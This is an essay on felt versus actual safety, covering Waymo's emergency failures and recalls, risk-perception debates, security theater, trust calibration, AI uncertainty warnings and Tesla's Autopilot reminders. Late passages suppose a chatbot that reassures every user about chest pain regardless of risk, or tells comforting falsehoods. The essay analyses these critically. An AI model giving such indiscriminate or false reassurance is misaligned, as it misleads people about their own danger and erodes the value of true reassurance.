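Waymo's crash statistics don't capture all the harm its cars can cause. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a city hearing, reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at a substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. If a patient had died waiting for that ambulance, the crash statistics would not have included the death.

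The cars also failed together because they all relied on the same remote staff, whereas one human driver's confusion at a dark junction doesn't spread to the driver at the next. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that by March Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of frozen cars could block rescuers after an earthquake. People who found the videos alarming had noticed a real risk, one that a crash rate averaged over millions of ordinary miles is little help in judging.

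Waymo apologized at the hearing. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. If that works, the cars will look more competent and stay out of the way of ambulances.

### Losing confidence after one mistake

People tend to lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated a version of it in 2015. They let some people watch a statistical model make forecasts, then asked everyone whether to rely on the model or on a human forecaster. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

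This fear is consistent with the evidence on complacency, because the same person can have both reactions. Neither closely matches how often the system fails. Months without trouble lead people to stop checking a system, and one conspicuous failure can then lead them to stop using it.

In the forecasting experiments, avoiding the better forecaster was simply a mistake. With cars, it makes some sense to react more strongly to a machine's error than to a person's. If one Waymo ignores a road-closure sign, every car running the same software may do it too, whereas we learn little about other drivers when one person ignores the sign.

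### Faults that justified caution

In June 2026, Waymo recalled its fleet after several cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In the autumn, three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market.

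A few days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerned police directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision. Nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, but Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it couldn't show whether the regulator was overreacting.

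Regulators also had reason to doubt Waymo's repairs. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after the software update that was supposed to prevent them. Federal investigators are also examining a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

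All of this is consistent with the 95% figure. A self-driving car can be much safer than human drivers overall and still be worse at a specific task, such as noticing that a lane is closed. A parent who worries about school buses is asking about one such task.

### Devices that people rejected

The seat-belt interlock shows what can happen when engineers ignore how a safety device feels to use. In 1974, US regulators required new cars to have a device that kept them from starting until the people in front had buckled up. It worked, but Victor told Slotkin that people found it "intrusive, patronizing, and prone to annoying glitches". A heavy bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Congress outlawed the requirement within a year. In the formula, the reduction per use was large, but the share of use fell towards zero.

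Airbags are a closer parallel for driverless cars than the interlock, which people resented more than they feared. The first airbags inflated with so much force that they killed some people in low-speed crashes, mostly children and small adults. Slotkin concludes that the public was right that airbags were dangerous but misjudged how dangerous. Regulators kept airbags and let carmakers make them less forceful, which removed much of the reason for the fear.

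### Measuring experience separately, as hospitals do

American hospitals measure how patients experience their care separately from how well the treatment works. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began publishing results from a standard patient survey in 2008, and by 2012 it had tied part of hospitals' payments to those results. The public can therefore see when a hospital has low infection rates but poor experience scores.

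The two measures are related because patients' experience affects what they do next. Slotkin describes a woman whose knee replacement went perfectly. The next morning she overheard two nurses arguing outside her room and felt that the staff weren't working together. She missed her follow-up appointment and later moved to another practice. Thomas Lee, chief medical officer at Press Ganey, a company that runs patient surveys, told Slotkin that patients who feel ignored or disrespected are more likely to be readmitted, even after adjusting for diagnosis.

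Press Ganey did those analyses internally, and it sells the surveys. An overstretched ward might also both ignore its patients and treat them worse, in which case better manners alone wouldn't keep people out of hospital. But felt safety and actual safety are worth measuring separately, however strongly one affects the other. Lee wants driverless car companies to measure felt safety as carefully as they measure crashes, and to publish the results. A company that did so could tell whether bookings fell because its cars drove worse or because unflattering videos of them had spread that week.

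### When a company should try to make people feel safer

Under the formula, companies seem to have a strong reason to reassure passengers. With a 10% share of use and an 80% reduction in injuries, one more percentage point of use prevents another 0.8% of injuries, while one more point of reduction prevents another 0.1%. A one-point gain from winning over nervous passengers therefore prevents eight times as many injuries as a one-point gain from better engineering. With a 40% share and a 50% reduction, the two gains are nearly equal, at 0.5% and 0.4%.

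But the argument holds only if the system actually reduces injuries. If it raises them by 50%, reassurance that increases its share from 10% to 40% turns a 5% rise in total injuries into a 20% rise.

In 2023, Waymo and Cruise both ran driverless cars in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared the two companies' early crash rates with those of human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo's rate was lower than the human drivers' rate, and Cruise's was significantly higher. The data covered only about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, and the count included minor crashes. Still, a campaign to make people comfortable with driverless cars in general would have encouraged them to ride with both companies.

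Cruise also suffered for trying to look safer than it was. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a woman into the path of one of Cruise's cars, which ran her over and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, eventually closed it down.

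The same limit applies within one company. Waymo can reasonably tell a nervous passenger in Phoenix that its cars are safer than the average driver on city streets. It doesn't yet have the evidence to say the same about freeways, or about snow, which rarely falls in the cities where it built its safety record.

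## Whether fear and reassurance should count as well as injury

Fear that keeps people out of a safer taxi matters even to someone who counts only injuries. It is less obvious what to do about fear that injures nobody, or comfort based on a mistake. Economists and lawyers have disagreed about this for decades, often over chemicals and drinking water.

### The water in Happyville

Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, posed the disagreement as a puzzle. The reader is the director of environmental protection in Happyville, a town of 1,000 adults with a natural contaminant in its drinking water. Every resident thinks the contaminant may be causing the town's high cancer rate and really would pay $1,000 a year to get rid of it. The ten best risk assessors in the world, some of whom work for an activist group, have found no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director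 has explained this well and often, but the residents distrust all officials and are still frightened.

Portney asks whether removing the contaminant is worth $1 million a year, nothing, or something in between. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, which gives $1 million. If the only point of clean water is to prevent illness, removal is worth nothing.

"Nothing" is slightly too low, because the assessors admit that nobody could ever prove the substance harmless. But this doubt adds little. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all ten are wrong and the water would kill one resident in 10,000 each year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, cleaning the water is worth $1 a year to each resident. The other $999 would have to be justified by the fear itself, or by respect for what the residents want.

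Portney then changes the story so that a factory put the substance in the water, the $1,000 figure comes from a state-of-the-art survey, and somebody has sued the factory. Anyone who answered "$1 million" the first time now has to decide whether the factory owes $1 million a year for a harm that the best experts can't find.

One can consistently approve of the cleaning and reject the damages, because residents who buy a treatment plant spend their own money on their own peace of mind, whereas a damages award makes someone else pay for it. But the factory put the substance there without asking anyone, and the residents' fear is one result.

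### Why a director who believes the experts may still clean the water

In *Regulation in Happyville*, Salanié and Treich (2009) compare two well-meaning directors deciding whether to clean harmless water that residents believe is dangerous. The populist director judges welfare by the residents' beliefs and therefore invests in cleaning. Salanié and Treich show that the paternalistic director, who relies on the director's own beliefs about the risk, may also clean the water because the director has to take into account how residents respond to regulation.

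Suppose each resident spends $50 a year on bottled water they don't need. Cleaning the supply would cost $40 per resident each year and would end the purchases. Nobody's health would improve, but the town would save $10 per resident, so even a director who is certain the water is harmless should clean it rather than do nothing.

An information campaign might be cheaper still. Suppose it costs $5 a head and persuades a share *p* of the residents, who then stop buying bottled water. Cleaning beats the campaign when

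$$40 < 5 + 50(1 - p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 0.3$$

| Policy | Cost of the policy per head | Spending on bottled water per head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| Campaign that persuades 10% | $5 | $45 | $50 |
| Campaign that persuades 30% | $5 | $35 | $40 |
| Campaign that persuades 60% | $5 | $20 | $25 |
| Clean the water | $40 | $0 | $40 |

In Portney's town, the director's explanations have persuaded nobody, so *p* is about zero and cleaning wins.

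These totals leave out residents' fear, which bottled water may not remove because people still cook and wash with tap water. If the remaining worry is as bad as losing $20 a year, the campaign matches cleaning the water only if it persuades half the residents, instead of 30%. The paternalistic director would then pay up to $70 per person for a treatment plant, and the populist director up to $1,000. Both would pay for a plant that costs $40 per person, but only the populist would pay for one that costs $300.

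The illustration assumes that people who don't believe officials about the contaminant will believe them about the treatment plant. They might instead take the plant as an admission that the water was dangerous and start worrying about something else in it.

It also assumes that everyone is equally afraid. If only 600 of the 1,000 residents bought bottled water, cleaning would save $30 per resident and cost $40, and 400 people would pay for something they never wanted. In *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism* (2005), Salanié and Treich note that the public's perceptions differ from person to person as well as from the experts', and they treat such disagreement as a fundamental aspect of a risk.

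### Counting the risk and the belief separately

Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, offers a framework in which people's well-being depends on both the objective risk and the risk they perceive, because fear is unpleasant and beliefs affect choices. Johansson-Stenman's earlier paper, *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* (2003), argues that policy should serve people's expected welfare, not their preferences, and accepts that this sometimes means some paternalism.

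One simple way to write the idea down is

$$\text{cost to a person} = r(q)\,L + F(q) + D(q)$$

Here *r* is the actual risk, *q* is the risk the person perceives, and *L* is the loss if the harm happens. *F* is the cost of fear and *D* is what the person spends on precautions. The actual risk can depend on *q*, because people who see no danger don't protect themselves. In Happyville, *r* is zero whatever anyone believes, *D* is $50 and *F* is $20.

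Johansson-Stenman gives rules for public spending on safety and information. In terms of this formula, a safety investment is worth making if it lowers the sum of the three costs by more than its price. Information is worth paying for as long as another dollar spent on it lowers that sum by more than a dollar. The framework also covers taxes that correct people's mistakes. If a snack does $1 of damage to the buyer's future health and the buyer expects only 40 cents of it, a 60-cent tax makes up the difference.

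Suppose people in another town face a yearly risk of death of 2 in 100,000 but believe it is 20 in 100,000. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, removing 1 in 100,000 of actual risk is worth $100 per person. Each 1 in 100,000 of perceived risk causes $3 worth of fear and $5 of spending on useless precautions per person. The town could halve the actual risk, halve the perceived risk, or do both.

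| What the town does | Value by actual risk | Value by perceived risk | Value when both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs a pipe and nobody notices | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Installs a visible filter that removes nothing harmful | $0 | $1,000 | $80 |
| Installs a visible filter that works | $100 | $1,000 | $180 |

A town that considers only perceived risk has no reason to prefer the working filter to the useless one. If it also considers actual risk, the working filter is clearly best, but the useless one still has some value because it reassures people.

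The ranking of the first two depends on the dollar value assigned to fear. If each unit of perceived risk caused $6 of fear instead of $3, the useless filter would be worth $110 and would rank above the repaired pipe. Asking people what they would pay to remove a danger doesn't reveal the right value, because most of what a frightened person would pay may be to avoid an illness they were never going to get. Researchers would need to measure the worry more directly, for example by how much sleep people lose.

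### Values and errors

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks governments should respond mostly to actual risk. In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries with those of its own experts in the late 1980s. The public's main concerns included radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites, which the experts did not rate as high risks. The experts did rate indoor radon as a high risk, but the public put it near the bottom. The agency was somewhat concerned that its policies seemed to follow the public's priorities.

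Sunstein's essay reviews work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who sides with the public more often than Sunstein does. Slovic argues that experts mainly count expected deaths, while other people also mind a risk more if they dread it, if it is new or could cause a catastrophe, if they didn't choose it or can't control it, or if it falls unfairly on some people or on future generations. He calls this a "rival rationality" and thinks it reflects legitimate concerns that expert assessments usually omit.

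Sunstein accepts part of this. People seem willing to pay more to prevent a death from cancer than a sudden, unexpected one, and that preference isn't confused. The EPA tried to quantify such concerns when it analysed limits on arsenic in drinking water. One of its calculations raised the value of reducing the risk by 7% because people hadn't chosen it and couldn't control it. With that adjustment, preventing 94 deaths from arsenic counts for slightly more than preventing 100 deaths from a risk that people had chosen. An adjustment this small lets the public's values decide close cases without overriding large differences in the number of deaths.

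But Sunstein thinks that much of the gap between the public and the experts comes from mistakes. People overestimate deaths from tornadoes and homicide, which make the news, and underestimate deaths from asthma and diabetes. Many believe that a chemical is either safe or dangerous whatever the dose, and that natural chemicals are less harmful than man-made ones. He advises responding to "people's values, not to their errors".

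In principle, giving people the facts and seeing whether they change their minds can distinguish a fear that expresses a value from one that rests on a factual mistake. In 1994 the Senate questioned Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court nominee who wanted specialists to have more say over risk. Joe Biden, then a senator, said during the questioning that Americans know coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactors do, but fear the reactors more anyway. If that is true, their fear expresses a value. The residents of Happyville, by contrast, want the water cleaned because they think it may cause cancer, and would presumably stop wanting it cleaned if they believed the assessors.

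The test works badly when people have reason to distrust whoever supplies the facts. Slovic found that toxicologists who work for industry are far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities. It is therefore reasonable for people to discount a company's reassuring figures about its own product, even if the figures are right. Sunstein replies that toxicologists differ much less from one another than they do from everyone else.

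The agreement of everyone in Happyville is also weak evidence of danger, because a thousand frightened residents may have only one or two independent reasons for fear between them. Sunstein describes how fear can spread when people who know little about a danger sensibly rely on one another. One person believes a worried friend, a third believes them both, and soon a sceptic has to reject the opinion of a whole community.

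Sunstein objects to leaving everything to the experts because some deaths are worse than others and because a safety policy won't work if the public has no confidence in it. The second objection gives a practical reason to care about fear, much as the bottled water example does. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, but the reaction imposed enormous costs, partly through stricter rules and fewer reactors in operation. Slovic wants risk assessments to include consequences like these. Sunstein could agree and still refuse to treat the fear as evidence about the danger.

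Sunstein has the better argument in the Happyville case, because nothing on Slovic's list justifies spending $1 million a year to remove a harmless substance. Slovic's case is stronger when the danger is real and people disagree about who has to bear it.

### Measures that mainly reassure

Schneier coined "security theater" in 2003 for measures that make people feel safe but accomplish little, according to the profile *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007). Schneier's targets included the billions of dollars spent making air travellers take off their shoes and pour out their water. But Schneier's *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) defends a few such measures.

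One is an electronic bracelet for newborn babies, which sets off an alarm if somebody carries the baby out of the maternity ward. Over 22 years, about 233 infants were abducted in the United States, or one in every 375,000 births, while one baby in 145 died in infancy. Schneier thinks hospitals use the bracelets mainly to help mothers relax when staff take the baby away for tests.

Whether a bracelet counts as theatre depends partly on its price. About 4 million babies are born in the country each year, so the figures imply ten or eleven abductions a year. If bracelets cost $2 per baby and stopped every abduction, each one prevented would cost about $750,000, which many parents would think good value for the protection alone. At $50 per baby, each would cost about $19 million, and the case for the bracelets would depend much more on parents' peace of mind.

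Schneier supports such reassurance only when people feel less safe than they are, because it then brings their feelings closer to the facts. After a series of poisonings in the 1980s, drug companies put seals on medicine packages. A poisoner can get a syringe through a seal, but the seals calmed a fear that was out of proportion to the risk. After September 2001, National Guard troops stood in American airports with no bullets in their guns. Schneier thinks this was probably right too, because it reassured a jittery public that flying was safe. It may also have prevented some road deaths, if it led frightened travellers to fly instead of drive.

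Too much reassurance leaves people feeling safer than they are, which Schneier also considers bad. He adds that most security theatre isn't worth its cost, and that politicians and companies usually use it to avoid the hard work of making people secure.

The condition covers how safe people feel, but not why they feel that way. Travellers who saw the troops correctly concluded that flying was fairly safe, but they did so because they wrongly believed the soldiers could stop an attack. Such false beliefs can cause trouble later. Someone who thinks a seal makes tampering impossible has no reason to check an odd-looking pill. And once travellers learn that the guns were empty, they have less reason to believe the next reassurance, even if it is true.

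### Comfort that rests on a falsehood

A dishonest director in Happyville could, on paper, save more with a fake treatment plant than with a real one. For $2 a head, the town could put up a building with empty tanks and announce that the water was now clean. Residents would stop worrying and stop buying bottled water. The fake would save $68 a head, while a real plant would save $30, and nobody would fall ill because the water was already harmless. Anyone who counts only the costs in the formula should therefore prefer the fake plant.

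Now suppose the water really is contaminated, and the residents feel fine because the director has lied to them. Each faces an expected loss of $300 a year from illness. If they knew, each would buy a $50 filter that removes both the danger and the worry, so the lie saves each of them $50 but leaves them with the $300 loss. If they had no way to reduce the danger, the truth would only cause each of them $20 worth of worry, and by the same arithmetic the lie would leave them better off.

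So on welfare grounds, false reassurance is wrong when people could have protected themselves, and may be acceptable when they couldn't. Sleeping well seems good for someone even if a lie is the reason. But a director who lies has to be confident that the residents have no use for the truth. If they knew it, they might want to move away, have their children tested or vote the director out.

Thoma (2020) discusses reasons to defer to people's own view of their interests even though that view can be wrong. One is the value of autonomy, and another is humility about how well outsiders can know what is good for someone else. Neither reason obliges the director to agree with the residents about chemistry, but both count against deceiving them, since people can't judge a danger for themselves if somebody has hidden it from them.

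Thoma also describes an approach, developed by the economist Robert Sugden, in which the rules people live under must be justifiable to each citizen. This is a problem for the director, who can't justify the fake plant to the residents without revealing that it's fake. People could still agree to a general practice in advance, as volunteers in a drug trial do when they accept that they may get a placebo without knowing it. Someone could similarly tell a chatbot that they don't want to hear survival statistics for their illness.

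That person has agreed to let the chatbot leave something out. Agreeing to comforting falsehoods is harder, because anyone who does so then has a reason to doubt every comforting answer, including the true ones.

Many people would also object to the fake plant because they think the director wrongs the residents by lying, even if the lie never harms them. They can accept that the comfort is a real benefit and still say that the director had no right to provide it this way.

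### When other people bear the risk

False reassurance is harder to defend when someone else can get hurt. Suppose a soothing dashboard display is worth 10 cents a trip to drivers who supervise a partly automated car, but makes them look at the road less. Over 10,000 trips, it provides $1,000 of comfort. If it also adds a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a pedestrian over those trips, and a death is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is also $1,000. The benefits of a slightly more soothing display with the same risk would exceed the expected loss.

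The sum weighs the pedestrian's life against the drivers' comfort, although the pedestrian gets none of the comfort and never agreed to the risk. Even drivers who knew exactly what the display did could consent only for themselves. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, doubts that the usual "objective" model of risk captures everything essential about it. Who bears a risk and whether they accepted it are plausible examples of what a single expected value leaves out, and both are on Slovic's list.

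This can't be a complete ban on endangering others for comfort, because that would rule out driving to a restaurant. But a diner who drives carefully can enjoy the meal without being mistaken about anything. The display adds danger by making drivers think the road needs less attention than it does, and the manufacturer could remove it at little cost.

Mistaken fear can also burden other people. If frightened residents persuade their city to ban a driverless taxi that injures fewer people than human drivers do, some of the extra injuries will happen to people who weren't afraid of it. They are a little like Portney's factory owner, who has to pay for a fear that the experts think is unfounded.

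Some fear deserves weight even when no injury follows. Suppose a driverless car correctly calculates that it can pass a cyclist with 20 centimetres to spare. The cyclist can't know this and has good reason to be frightened by a car that close. The car's designers can prevent the fear by leaving more room, which delays the passenger by a few seconds. The extra room reassures the cyclist without deceiving them, and it makes a collision less likely if the calculation is ever wrong.

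### Comfort as an aim for a route planner or a chatbot

These arguments give a route planner some reason to count comfort. In the earlier example, the canal path had three injuries per million trips and the street had two. If an injury costs the rider the equivalent of $50,000, the path's extra risk costs 5 cents a trip. A rider who knows this and still prefers the path because it is quiet and away from lorries has expressed a value in Sunstein's sense, and the planner has no good reason to overrule them.

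A rider who chooses the path because they think it has fewer injuries is mistaken. That rider and one who chooses it for comfort might both rate it 4.6 out of 5, so the designer can't tell from the rating alone why they prefer it. The planner could show people the injury rates for both routes and see which one they then choose. If most still choose the path, the designer can treat its comfort as a benefit they would endorse.

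With a chatbot, the case for comfort depends more on honesty, because reassurance is useful only if it tells people something about their risk. Suppose 1,000 people ask about chest pain and 50 of them need a hospital. If the chatbot reassures all of them, a reassured person still has a 5% chance of needing a hospital, the same as before they asked. If it reassures 800 of the 950 who don't need a hospital and 5 of the 50 who do, a reassured person's chance falls to about 0.6% (5/805).

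The first chatbot may comfort more people today, but anyone who finds out how it works has no reason to be comforted by it again. The second alarms 150 people who were fine. Johansson-Stenman's framework counts their fear as a real harm, which gives the developer a reason to alarm fewer of them. The developer could make the chatbot better at recognising who is ill. It could also have the chatbot send fewer people to hospital, but that might leave more than 5 of the 50 at home.

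## Trust calibration: matching people's confidence to the actual risk

Reassurance about chest pain is useful only if it goes mainly to people who are well. Similarly, trust in a machine makes people safer only if it is high where the machine performs well and low where it performs badly.

Lee and See use "calibration" for how closely a person's trust matches what a system can do. They also consider how trust varies, because trust that is right on average can still mislead people. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. If a driver trusts lane centring 80% on a dry motorway and 75% in a snowstorm, but the system gets much worse in snow, the driver's trust has poor resolution. Specificity is whether people trust the right function at the right moment. A Waymo passenger might reasonably feel confident on an ordinary city street but not near a closed freeway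 lane or during a blackout.

Telling people to trust machines less may not help. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. They suggest that more trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how well a system is working, though they say this needs more research.

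### Measuring calibration

One way to measure calibration is to ask people how likely each of a system's answers is to be right, group the answers by stated confidence, and check how many in each group were right:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose someone is 90% confident in 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% confident in another 50, of which 30 are right. They are ten points too confident about the first 50 and perfectly calibrated on the others, so the calibration error is five points.

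People's stated confidence may not match what they do, so researchers also measure reliance by counting how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Three users each say they trust it 80%, and each accepts 80 of its answers.

| | Accepts answers at random | Follows it only on hard questions | Spots most mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
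| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 60 | 78 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| User's final answers that are correct | 68 | 60 | 96 |

In a survey, all three users would appear perfectly calibrated on average. Yet the first two would get more answers right, 80 in total, if they accepted every answer from the system. The second user overrules the system on 20 questions that look easy, where it is right, and follows it on the hard ones, where it makes all its mistakes. A developer can detect this only by testing people on cases with known answers, including some where the system is wrong.

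### Telling people the limits beforehand

A developer can tell people what a system does badly before they use it. Two German driving-simulator experiments from 2019 tested this with automated cars. In the first, 31 people repeatedly rated their trust on a seven-point scale. Among those whose car malfunctioned and pulled over, average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then recovered to 5.74 by the next rating.

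In the second experiment, the researchers told about half of the 47 participants that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and had them experience a malfunction in a practice drive. When the car malfunctioned later, their trust barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67, while the other participants' trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13. The warning didn't discourage people either, since trust before the main drive was about the same with it (5.19) as without it (5.33).

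The groups that experienced the malfunction had only 11 and 12 people, and it is unclear whether the explanation or the practice made the difference. The experiments measured trust, not whether people supervised the car better. Steady trust after a failure makes sense if the briefing covered that kind of failure. If it didn't, the driver has learned something new about the car and should probably trust it less.

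### Stating how uncertain an answer is

A language model can also attach warnings to individual answers. The warnings help only if wrong answers get them more often than right ones. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and attaches a warning to 30, including 15 of the wrong ones. An answer with a warning then has a 50% chance of being wrong, and one without has about a 7% chance (5/70).

Models often have the information they need to do this well. Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations made people too confident in a model's answers, and that people judged the answers better when the wording reflected the model's internal confidence. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions and gave some of the participants help from an AI search engine. When the AI's answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but",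 people agreed with it less and got more questions right. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which weren't statistically significant. People still accepted some wrong answers even when the AI used the personal phrase.

Developers can discourage such warnings by how they score a model. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two now-obsolete models on short factual questions.

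| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A developer who counts only right answers will prefer o4-mini, although it was wrong almost three times as often. A fairer score gives one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and minus *k* for a wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance *p* of being right satisfies

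$$p > k(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

Suppose a model earns one point for a right answer, loses *k* points for a wrong one, and gets zero for not answering. If *k* = 1, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and if *k* = 3, when it is more than 75% sure. With *k* = 1, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4. For advice about danger, *k* should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

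Caution makes a model less useful, and some people may switch to one that always sounds sure. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) also warns against cosmetic displays of uncertainty. It recommends showing users the exact passages that support a claim and pointing out sources that conflict.

### Asking for the person's own judgement first

People who see an AI's answer before forming a view may never look for evidence against it. An interface can counter this by making them commit to an answer first, or by making the AI's answer slower or harder to get. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to get it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who were simply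 shown a suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a developer who followed the ratings would remove them.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may help because it keeps the person's mistakes separate from the AI's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who spots 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI that spots 70%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a hazard 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). The AI can therefore make the laboratory safer even though it spots fewer hazards than the researcher. If the researcher is tired and spots only half the hazards, the AI cuts the share missed from 50% to 15%.

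Radpour notes that the benefit shrinks when people defer to the AI. Suppose the researcher stops looking in a share *d* of cases and relies on the AI alone. The share of hazards missed becomes

$$0.06(1-d) + 0.30\,d$$

This exceeds the researcher's own rate of 20% when *d* is above about 58%. Using the AI makes a researcher safer if they defer less than that and less safe if they defer more.

However, deciding first doesn't always improve the result. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to different ways of diagnosing cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, those who gave their own first averaged 82%, and those with ordinary reference tools averaged 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, and the AI scored 90% alone. When an AI is that accurate, following it blindly does little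 harm, and an independent judgement has fewer mistakes to correct. Deciding first should matter more when the AI is often wrong, or when its mistakes are serious and a person could catch them.

Having to decide first also takes time. Kasneci and Kasneci would reserve such steps for decisions with large consequences and have people justify those decisions in their own words. Their article proposes this but doesn't test whether people would write real justifications or paste in the same sentence every time.

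### Attention reminders

Reminders are meant to correct behaviour in the moment, without first changing what people believe. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. Autopilot, the car's partial automation system, checked for force on the steering wheel. If it detected too little, a blue light flashed on the screen. If the driver still didn't respond, the car beeped, then slowed down and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

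| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-level reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Drivers with a hand on the wheel when a reminder began | 80% | 43% |
| Times the car disabled automatic steering | 9 | 1 |

The drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before anything unpleasant happened. They became inattentive more often but for shorter periods, and by the fourth week they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Around first-level reminders, the share of time they looked away from both the road and the display rose by nine percentage points. All of them had received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road, so knowing the rules at the start wasn't enough to prevent this.

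Force on the wheel was also a poor proxy for attention. In about half of the first-level cases where the video was clear enough to judge, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Drivers silenced 126 reminders by nudging the wheel with a knee or another body part.

The reminders may still have made driving safer, because long lapses are more dangerous than short ones and the escalated alerts became rarer. Mueller and colleagues didn't measure crash risk, and they coded the drivers' behaviour only around reminders, so we can't tell from the study whether driving became safer. One driver also accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car disabled automatic steering. Starting reminders earlier and escalating them faster might leave drivers less time for other activities, but the team says this needs testing. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes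 a companion study of Volvo drivers, which linked partial automation to more distraction in all three groups it followed.

### Crash reports with miles attached

People can't learn the rate of serious crashes from their own trips, so they depend on published figures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of driverless and partly automated cars under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. In a 2026 comment, IIHS asked the agency to also require standardized reports of miles travelled.

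Crash counts can mislead without mileage, just as injury counts can when streets have different amounts of cycling. A fair comparison for partly automated cars needs the miles driven with the system on and the type of road, since drivers mostly use these systems on easy roads.

The crash counts are incomplete too. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, the latest version of the order now requires companies to report a crash in which a partly automated car had to be towed only if somebody died or went to hospital, the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, or an airbag inflated. NHTSA's change took effect on 16 June 2025, so a fall in reported crashes after that date wouldn't by itself show that the cars had become safer.

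### Product names

A product's name affects what people expect of it before they use it. In a survey that IIHS published in 2019, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system named "Autopilot". For each of the four other system names, 33% or fewer thought so.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) also quotes Tesla's claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV gave the company 60 days to act on the name "Autopilot", and Tesla avoided suspension by dropping the name from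 its marketing in the state. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

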